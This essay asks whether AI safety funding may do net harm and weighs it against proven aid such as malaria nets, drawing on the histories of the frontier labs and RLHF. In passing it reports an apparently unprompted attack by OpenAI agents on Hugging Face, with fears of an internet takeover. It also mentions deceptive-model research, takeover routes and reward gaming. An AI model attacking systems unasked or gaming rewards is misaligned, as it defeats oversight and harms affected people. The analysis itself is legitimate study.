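# The risk that AI safety funding does net harm, as a reason to give to proven aid instead

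## The argument and the two kinds of giving it compares

AI safety funding is philanthropic money meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research, training, policy work and attempts to influence the companies that build AI. Proven aid means health and anti-poverty programmes whose direct effects researchers have measured in controlled trials, such as insecticide-treated bednets against malaria. Some donors and critics hold that AI safety funding can make the dangers of AI worse, while proven aid almost never leaves people worse off. They conclude that a careful donor should prefer the aid. Much of the dispute takes place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money does the most good. Its members fund both.

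More people will soon face this choice. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Suppose one of those employees has $100,000 to give and is choosing between bednets and an AI safety research group.

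GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that providing one mosquito net costs about $6. It estimates that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. At those averages, $100,000 provides about 16,700 nets and saves about 18 lives.

GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains how the organisation arrives at such estimates. For this grant, its largest ever, GiveWell started from a systematic review of net studies. It then compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell also used surveys to learn how long the nets last. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a distribution, but only about half did two years later, so GiveWell is paying for more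 frequent distributions in up to five provinces. Some inputs are still weak. The figure for how many Congolese children die of malaria rests partly on models, and GiveWell calls the underlying data imprecise.

The AI safety group might spend the $100,000 on training a model to be deceptive and looking for ways to detect the deception. It can report whether its detector worked, but it is much harder to tell whether the detector makes a catastrophe less likely. That depends on whether companies adopt it, whether it still works on later, more capable models, and what those companies would have done without it. A household survey can't measure averted catastrophes, so the donor has to rely on a theory about future events, though it may be a good theory.

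Funders already give large sums on the basis of theories like this. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It also helped pay for the Congolese nets, so the two kinds of giving do not come from separate groups of funders.

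### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. AI safety grants have a substantial chance of doing net harm.
2. Proven aid rarely does net harm.
3. Such a difference is a reason to prefer proven aid.

A grant does net harm when its bad effects outweigh its good ones, compared with not making the grant. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which can be much smaller than what the money paid for. For example, GiveWell expects its Congo grant to distribute around 92 million nets but thinks that 46 million of them would have reached people anyway.

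The sign of an effect is whether it is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of its size. Sign uncertainty is serious doubt about the sign of an action's overall effect. An action backfires if it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. Backfiring is narrower than doing net harm. A law meant to prevent AI accidents would not backfire if it made them rarer, but it might still do more harm than good if it also helped a government crush its opponents.

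Critics outside the field have put forward a version of premise 1. Jacob Davis's Jacobin essay *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calls much technical safety research "double-edged" because it is closely tied to making AI more capable. The essay presents the Against Malaria Foundation as the standard example of effective giving.

People in the field concede much of this. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he called AI "a terrible cause to work in" for anyone who wants to be sure of doing no harm, and put the odds that a project helps only slightly above even. He suggested global poverty or farm animal welfare for people who want a smaller but robustly positive impact.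 He nevertheless thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on. Someone can therefore accept something close to premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

Premise 2 also needs a time limit. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if one judges bednets by their effects on all future generations, whether they do more good than harm becomes nearly as uncertain as it is for AI work. The premise is most plausible for effects that appear within years, on people who can be surveyed.

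### A weak and a strong reading of premise 3

On the weak reading, harm matters because it lowers expected value. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a grant has a chance *p* of doing an amount of good *G*, a chance *q* of doing an amount of harm *H*, and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is *pG* − *qH*. The donor calculates this for both options and picks the one with the higher expected value.

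In an invented example, the nets save 18 lives, and the AI safety grant has a 30% chance of saving 200 lives, a 20% chance of causing 200 deaths, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. The grant's expected value is 60 − 40 = 20 lives, so it beats the nets despite the 20% chance of harm. If the chance of harm were 22%, the expected value would be 16 lives, and the nets would be better. So on the weak reading, premises 1 and 2 do not establish the conclusion on their own. The donor also needs to know how large the possible benefits and harms are, and the evidence is thinnest on those quantities.

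On the strong reading, a donor should avoid harm even when doing so lowers expected value. A donor who refused any chance of harm could hardly give to anything, so most people drawn to this reading will want harm to count for more than an equal amount of good, but not to outweigh every amount of good. Suppose a donor counts each life lost as twice as important as each life saved. The AI safety grant in the first example then scores 60 − 80 = −20, so the donor buys nets.

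The two readings differ most when the stakes are high. If the AI grant's possible good and possible harm were both a hundred times larger, at 20,000 lives each, and the probabilities stayed the same, its expected value would rise to 2,000 lives and the nets would no longer be competitive. But for the donor who gives harm double weight, the grant's score would fall from −20 to −2,000. Defenders of AI safety funding usually appeal to the size of what is at risk, which is a forceful reply to the weak reading but can fail against the strong one, or even make the grant look worse. The strong reading is harder to defend, though, because a donor who follows it passes up an option that would save more lives on average.

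Bednets are attractive partly because their worst plausible result seems small compared with the expected benefit. When a distribution goes badly, the most likely outcome is that the nets go unused, and the trials give little sign of anything worse. The harm an AI safety grant could do has no comparable limit. People value such a grant because it might lower the odds of a disaster affecting everyone, but a grant with enough influence to do that may also have enough to raise them.

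### How AI safety work might do harm

Premise 1 does not specify how the harm would come about. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), a June post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives eight possibilities. Policy work, for example, may lead to bad regulation, conflict between great powers or a dangerous distribution of power, and activism may polarise people against the cause. Safety work may add to capabilities (what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it) and so speed up a technology that many in the field want to slow down. It may also create a false sense of security and help companies to look safer than they are. Schmied also worries that growth and professionalisation may erode integrity and clear thinking in the field's culture.

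The remaining three routes are stranger. Attempts to control AI systems may make them hostile. The systems may also have interests that matter morally, and controlling them could then be a serious wrong. Finally, much safety work makes a takeover by people using AI more likely relative to a takeover by AI itself, and the human takeover might be worse.

These routes call for different kinds of evidence. A historian can study whether safety research sped up AI, and a pollster can measure polarisation. But a donor cannot learn from any track record whether human tyrants would be worse than AI ones, so choosing grantees carefully does little for someone with that kind of doubt. A donor also cannot simply add the routes up. Schmied lists both the centralisation of power, which makes authoritarian rule more likely, and its decentralisation, which makes misuse more likely. A policy grant that pushes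 towards one generally pushes away from the other, so the donor has to judge whether it pushes in the better direction.

The list also reflects a longtermist point of view, which gives most weight to effects on the far future. One reader, Jamie Harris, suggested that if AI proves safe and useful, safety work may have delayed its benefits. Schmied replied that this is unimportant from a longtermist perspective. A donor who buys bednets because children are dying now may well count a ten-year delay to a new malaria vaccine as a harm.

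### Claims that are easy to confuse

A grant that achieves nothing does no harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, guessed that almost all AI safety work will end up making no difference, but that some of it is meaningfully more likely to help than to hurt if it does have an effect. Davis complains in Jacobin both that safety research has failed to produce a technical road map to safe AI and that it has improved the performance of AI systems. Only the second complaint supports premise 1. The first is a good reason to buy nets, because money spent on useless research could have saved lives, but it is the ordinary reason for preferring an effective charity to an ineffective one and needs no premise about harm.

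Possible harm is also different from expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Schmied's list shows that harm is possible in many ways but gives no probability for any of them. Someone who tried hard enough could make such a list for almost any activity; one of Karnofsky's examples is a safety researcher who annoys the wrong person at the wrong time. The list still matters, because a small probability of an enormous harm can be a large expected harm, but its length is poor evidence of how much harm to expect. Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work may backfire, goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to say which are greater without making an arbitrary judgement.

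The odds for one grant can differ greatly from the odds for the whole field. If 100 grants of equal size each have a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of hurting, and their results are independent, the chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is about 54%. With 10,000 such grants, it is about 98%. Karnofsky accepted a similar point, that noise falls as the sample grows, when Wiblin asked about doubling every type of safety work at once. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If most grants rest on one shared assumption, such as that companies will act on the research they are given, they may all fail together, and adding more gives little protection. A field can also do net harm through two or three very large mistakes, even if nearly all its grants are harmless.

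Finally, the harm that AI safety work has already done is different from the harm that the next grant would do. Schmied writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but still puts the chance that the field has been net positive so far at about 60%, stressing that this estimate is very tentative. The estimate is about the field's past, so the other 40% is not the chance that a new grant will do harm. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, counts against a new grant only to the extent that the same mechanism still operates or that the people choosing grants are prone to the same errors. Conditions can also change quickly enough that a concern no longer applies. Schmied left out the familiar concern that safety work would hold back the more careful companies and let others overtake them, partly because Anthropic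 had since taken the lead.

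## Money, staff and credibility given to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The main historical case for premise 1 is that people who feared advanced AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most advanced AI models. Their early supporters hoped to make them careful. Those efforts backfired if they mainly made AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

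It is fairly clear what these people contributed, but much less clear what would have happened without them. Most of the contributions were introductions, investments and career choices rather than grants, so only part of this history is directly relevant to philanthropy.

### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took general-purpose AI seriously. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about powerful AI, introduced the founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to the newspaper DT Next. In *The end is nigh*, Alton also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them to their first funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested early and advised the company.

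An introduction to an investor matters most when money is scarce, and for DeepMind that period was short. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, covers the early funding. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. Elon Musk, another investor, boasted about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014. Facebook had offered more. By then several rich companies were interested in DeepMind, so it no longer depended on anyone's introduction. It might not have lasted that long without Thiel, though the founders might also have found another backer within months.

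Concern about risk shaped DeepMind's plan as well as its funding. Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race. The plan failed partly because other people who were worried about AI did not trust Hassabis or Google to run it.

### OpenAI as a rival

Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, lost to Google, and stayed bitter. He had also quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In 2015 he, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit whose mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then helped set up a competitor.

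People worried about AI had been trying to bring AI researchers into the discussion. According to the podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts*, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, attended a 2015 meeting with Yudkowsky, Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI started soon afterwards, which suggests a connection but does not establish one.

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Critics of the AI safety movement often cite the remark as an admission that the movement helped create OpenAI. It is some evidence, since Altman co-founded the company. But he was also needling a man who thought OpenAI was endangering everyone, and his recollection seven years later is a poor guide to what he would have done without Yudkowsky's writing.

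Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, because much of Mallaby's own account describes Musk and Altman starting the race for reasons unrelated to competition with China. In the reviewer's reading, a few people's choices mattered a great deal, and fear of AI and wounded pride were among their motives. It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's founding was due to that fear, and harder still to say how much was due to the organisations that had spread it.

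### The 2017 grant

The clearest case of AI safety funding going to a frontier lab came two years later, in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

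Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably beneficial in itself, but it based its case for the grant on the partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that employed top researchers and were explicitly trying to build AI that would transform society. It expected the partnership to make safety research more respectable, inside OpenAI and elsewhere, and to improve its own understanding of the field. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on risk. The grant was much larger than its others in the area, and Open Philanthropy defended the size by saying it would invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

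In its published reasons for the grant, the foundation did not discuss whether $30 million might speed AI up. Three years after the grant, its staff were still unsure whether that effect, which critics now hold against the foundation, would be good or bad. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes a 2020 post in which their colleague Luke Muehlhauser asked whether accelerating AI would improve the odds of a good outcome, for example through faster economic growth, or raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving less time to prepare.

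Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI, which got the money. A donor who wanted an independent opinion would have looked elsewhere, though the advisers may well have been right about OpenAI's importance.

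Open Philanthropy's grant was a large part of OpenAI's income for a couple of years. Open Philanthropy said only that it was comfortable with its share of the lab's funding. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. A $10 million payment from the grant would have covered nearly a third of that. OpenAI has since put all donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, of which the grant makes up a little under a quarter. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, over 30 times as much as the grant.

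Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force, because a company doing similar work in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also argued that the grant could be good even if OpenAI's overall effect was bad, if the board seat improved decisions that OpenAI would have been making anyway. He did not count it among the foundation's worse grants.

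### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky defends the grant on the basis of the influence it bought. He was on the board in 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit arm that let it take Microsoft's money. Outsiders do not know what he argued for at the time. He left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year.

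In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to a new team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Some supporters of the grant took this as proof that the grant had worked. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the promise covered only computing power already secured, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 311-fold in four years, making a fifth of the 2023 amount less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share.

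On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner and Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted to dismiss him were off the board.

Some people who worry about AI think the four were right. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said after winning a Nobel Prize that he was proud of Sutskever, his former student, for firing Altman, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton…*. But the day after the dismissal, a forum commenter worried that Altman would either start a less careful lab or return and remove the safety-minded directors, who did leave the board when he returned.

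People disagree about whether this shows that the 2017 grant was a mistake. One defender later argued that prediction markets had given Altman's dismissal a real chance of lasting, and that if it had lasted, critics would not be calling the board seat ineffective. That is a fair point about luck, but the critic replied that Open Philanthropy had a close relationship with OpenAI and should have known more than people betting on a website. The board had also been weak ever since OpenAI became dependent on Microsoft, because a director's vote counts for little if the staff can leave together and a large investor will hire them.

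In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but held only about 26% of the equity. By then, nobody who had joined the board through the 2017 partnership was still on it. Judged by its own aim, the grant secured a few years of access and one decisive vote, whose result was later reversed. The largest unknown is what the access changed between 2017 and 2021. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years, partly to find out whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did. The answer would be better evidence than anything outsiders can reconstruct.

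### How much faster?

Several people weighed the grant's benefits and harms on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2023, before the board crisis. One commenter thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because a modest sum had bought influence over a leading lab. The main possible drawback, in this commenter's view, was that the grant served as an endorsement of OpenAI and drew members of the movement into jobs there. Another objected that this left out the most important harm, which was speeding up the AI race. Even a 0.001% speed-up, this commenter argued, could make the grant strongly net negative.

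The grant's defender replied that making the race 0.001% faster in exchange for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment seemed like an amazingly good trade. The objector leaned towards thinking that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure and open to persuasion.

All of these figures are guesses, not derived from data. If advanced AI takes 20 years to build, speeding it up by 0.001% saves less than two hours, and speeding it up by 0.1% saves about a week. On those numbers, the disagreement is over whether a somewhat more careful OpenAI is worth losing hours or days of preparation. Few people would hesitate to accept a loss of hours, and many would accept a loss of days.

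The grant's defender then said that the money mattered little, but guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. That is 2.5% to 15% of 20 years, thousands of times more than 0.001%. The defender added that the grant was not responsible for most of those people being there. Even a small share of the responsibility could still matter. If the grant's endorsement accounted for 5% of the staff effect, an invented figure, it would have brought AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. The objector concluded that if the guess about staff was anywhere near right, the grant looked worse than before.

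Early employees could help narrow down the grant's effect by saying why they joined OpenAI and where they would otherwise have worked. If most would have done similar research at Google, their presence at OpenAI changed little, but it may have changed a lot if most would have become academics or safety researchers. Budgets and correspondence from 2017 would show what OpenAI would have cut without the grant, or whether another donor was ready to pay.

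Google announced a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the technology did not depend on OpenAI. But Google had not offered LaMDA to the public as a product, and ChatGPT's public success changed Google's behaviour. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to move faster. Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime". OpenAI therefore probably did more to intensify the race than to bring forward the date when someone could build a chatbot.

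### Anthropic

Anthropic owes more to people worried about AI risk than DeepMind or OpenAI does. Its founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. These investors could expect a return, but they had an unusual interest in Anthropic's mission and invested before it had a product on sale. Google and Amazon later invested larger sums. The founders had led the work on OpenAI's best models, so they could perhaps have raised money from ordinary investors from the start, though probably with more pressure to sell something soon.

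Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, describes the motive as a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In this race, a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts talented people because of its good practices, which pushes competitors to copy those practices. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice.

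Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he is hardly a neutral judge of that. His concession leaves Anthropic's defenders and critics agreeing that the strategy accelerated the field, but disagreeing about how much and about what was gained in return.

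In Mallaby's account, Anthropic had built a product similar to ChatGPT but had not released it. OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to do so, and rushed ChatGPT out. Mallaby thinks the incentives for gradual release collapsed once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. If this is right, Anthropic helped to set off the most intense phase of the race even while holding back its own product, because the existence of a second capable lab was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

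### Two readings of the present

Critics see this history as a conflict of interest that has grown with the money. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to send billions of dollars to the movement. The worry is that if the people who fund AI safety hold Anthropic shares, and many of their advisers work there, they will find it harder to conclude that the company should not exist, even if they are sincere.

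Defenders answer that the same closeness has changed how labs behave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted if-then safety policies. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. Berger and Oehlsen list the development of these policies among the work they value, some of which their foundation has paid for. The policies are voluntary and companies can rewrite them, but they go further than what most industries have adopted before the law required it.

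The defenders' best recent evidence is that lab leaders have asked to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that companies must slow improvements in their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

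He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competing labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

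Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a leader gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position. Amodei's follow-up essay partly meets the objection by calling for legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

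AI safety funding does not deserve full credit for the calls. Amodei's stated reasons are events of mid-2026, which might also have frightened a chief executive with no ties to the movement. The link to the funding is stronger for his first step. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of the evaluators he means. METR grew out of a research group that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and it runs on donations. Without organisations like it, a lab that wanted outside checks would have had few competent people to do them.

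The calls also support the critics' case in one respect. If an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei believes, then anyone who used up a year or two earlier seems to have done serious harm. Amodei's view of a pause in 2023 suggests a reply. He thinks it would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If the movement's staff brought the arrival of both weak and dangerous models forward by a year, researchers would still have as long to study strong but not yet catastrophic models, and the year lost would, on Amodei's view, be one of the less useful ones.

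But legislators and safety researchers could have used the lost year even if the models of the time were uninformative. This reply also covers only the case where the whole schedule moves earlier. Competition can compress the schedule too, by making companies move from each model to a more dangerous one sooner than they otherwise would, which reduces the time that Amodei says is most valuable. Judging the harm would therefore require knowing how much the three labs shortened the later stages, and the forum's guess of six months to three years does not distinguish the two effects.

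### Whether past acceleration counts against the next grant

Even if the AI safety field did speed AI up, as critics claim, defenders can reply that this is weak evidence that the next grant will speed it up too, because the ways earlier support had this effect may no longer exist.

The reply is convincing on money and introductions. In 2017, $10 million covered nearly a third of OpenAI's yearly expenses. The whole $30 million would be 0.002% of Anthropic's valuation at its IPO. The labs no longer need philanthropists to pay for computing power or find them investors, so a donor would struggle to speed them up with a grant of ordinary size.

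Staff are a harder case because grants still help people get jobs at the labs. Berger and Oehlsen describe fellowships that prepare people for careers in nonprofits, government and AI companies. One more recruit makes much less difference at a company with thousands of employees than at OpenAI in 2017. But a funder who trains hundreds of people should want to know how many end up working on capabilities and what they would have done otherwise.

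Credibility can still do harm. A respected safety group that works with a lab may reassure regulators and job applicants more than the lab deserves, and this reassurance is more useful to a lab with more money. A donor could also repeat the past by backing a new company that promises to build powerful AI more carefully than the others. The record of the three labs is strong evidence about that kind of grant, because each began with some intention to be careful and added a competitor to the field.

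Whether or not the OpenAI grant accelerated anything, it shows the risk of relying on access to a lab. Open Philanthropy paid for a place inside the company and expected to gain influence, but lost that influence when it conflicted with what the staff and the main investor wanted. A new grant for an adviser or evaluator whom the company can dismiss carries the same risk, so the donor should ask what would keep the arrangement in place during a dispute. A grant for research that anyone can use, or for evaluators whose access the law guarantees, depends much less on a company's goodwill.

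## Safety research that makes AI more capable or falsely reassuring

Safety research that anyone can use does not depend on one lab's goodwill, but every lab can also use it to build a better product. Capability spillover is progress in capabilities that comes from safety work. For example, a researcher publishes a solution to a safety problem, and companies find that it also makes their models more useful. Customers then pay more, investors put in more money, and dangerous models may arrive sooner, even though no donor funded a lab.

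### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards the system for doing well, and the system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Such a formula is hard to write for a task like cleaning a table, and the system may find ways to score well that nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. The team, which came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, hoped this would help reduce the risk that AI systems pursue objectives at odds with human values.

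In their experiments an AI agent controlled a simulated robot or played Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the two clips scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person would prefer clip 1 was

*e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂).

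If the reward model gives two clips equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip. The agent trained to earn high scores from the reward model while people kept comparing new clips. Because the reward model supplied most of the feedback, the agent needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

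Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

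Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and presented the results as progress in alignment. But the training also improved the answers, as the raters judged them, more than making the model over 100 times larger did, and a company could sell that improvement.

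### Did RLHF make chatbots saleable?

OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, published a defence of his work on it. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had caused roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave companies finer control over that. The critic also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF, because the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff.

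Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was free, easy to use and built on a stronger model than GPT-3. He also argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If such methods were withheld, he expected part of any delay to be temporary, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then spend faster once they noticed their mistake.

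The InstructGPT results cast some doubt on his claim that imitation works "nearly as well". Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against their baseline, a model trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. Still, a model can lose most comparisons and be good enough to sell. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation had not been enough to prevent the aggression, but others in the discussion blamed poor training data.

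The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, but worried more that the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race that would be hard to regulate. RLHF is responsible for only part of the delay in either estimate.

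Christiano argued that early work on RLHF helped safety because researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until a basic method works. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF themselves. If so, the early work helped safety less than the researchers behind it hoped, and speeding up AI development by even a few weeks could outweigh the benefit.

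### How much spillover would outweigh the benefit

One contributor to these online debates proposed a rough formula. Let *A* be the share of AI researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Let *B* be how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities full-time. Let *C* be the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for capabilities arriving one month sooner. A month of work by the whole safety field then produces one month of safety progress, but does harm that takes *A* × *B* × *C* months of safety progress to offset.

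The contributor suggested 1–10% for *A*, 10% for *B* and 10 for *C*, which puts the harm at 1–10% of the benefit. With *A* at 10% and *C* at 10, the field does net harm only if *B* is above 100%, meaning that safety researchers speed AI up more by accident than they would on purpose.

People who worry about advanced AI may have had unusually valuable ideas about how to build it, if they understood earlier than others how it would develop. This was most plausible around 2017, when few people in the industry were thinking about such systems, and it is much less plausible now that every frontier lab is trying to build them.

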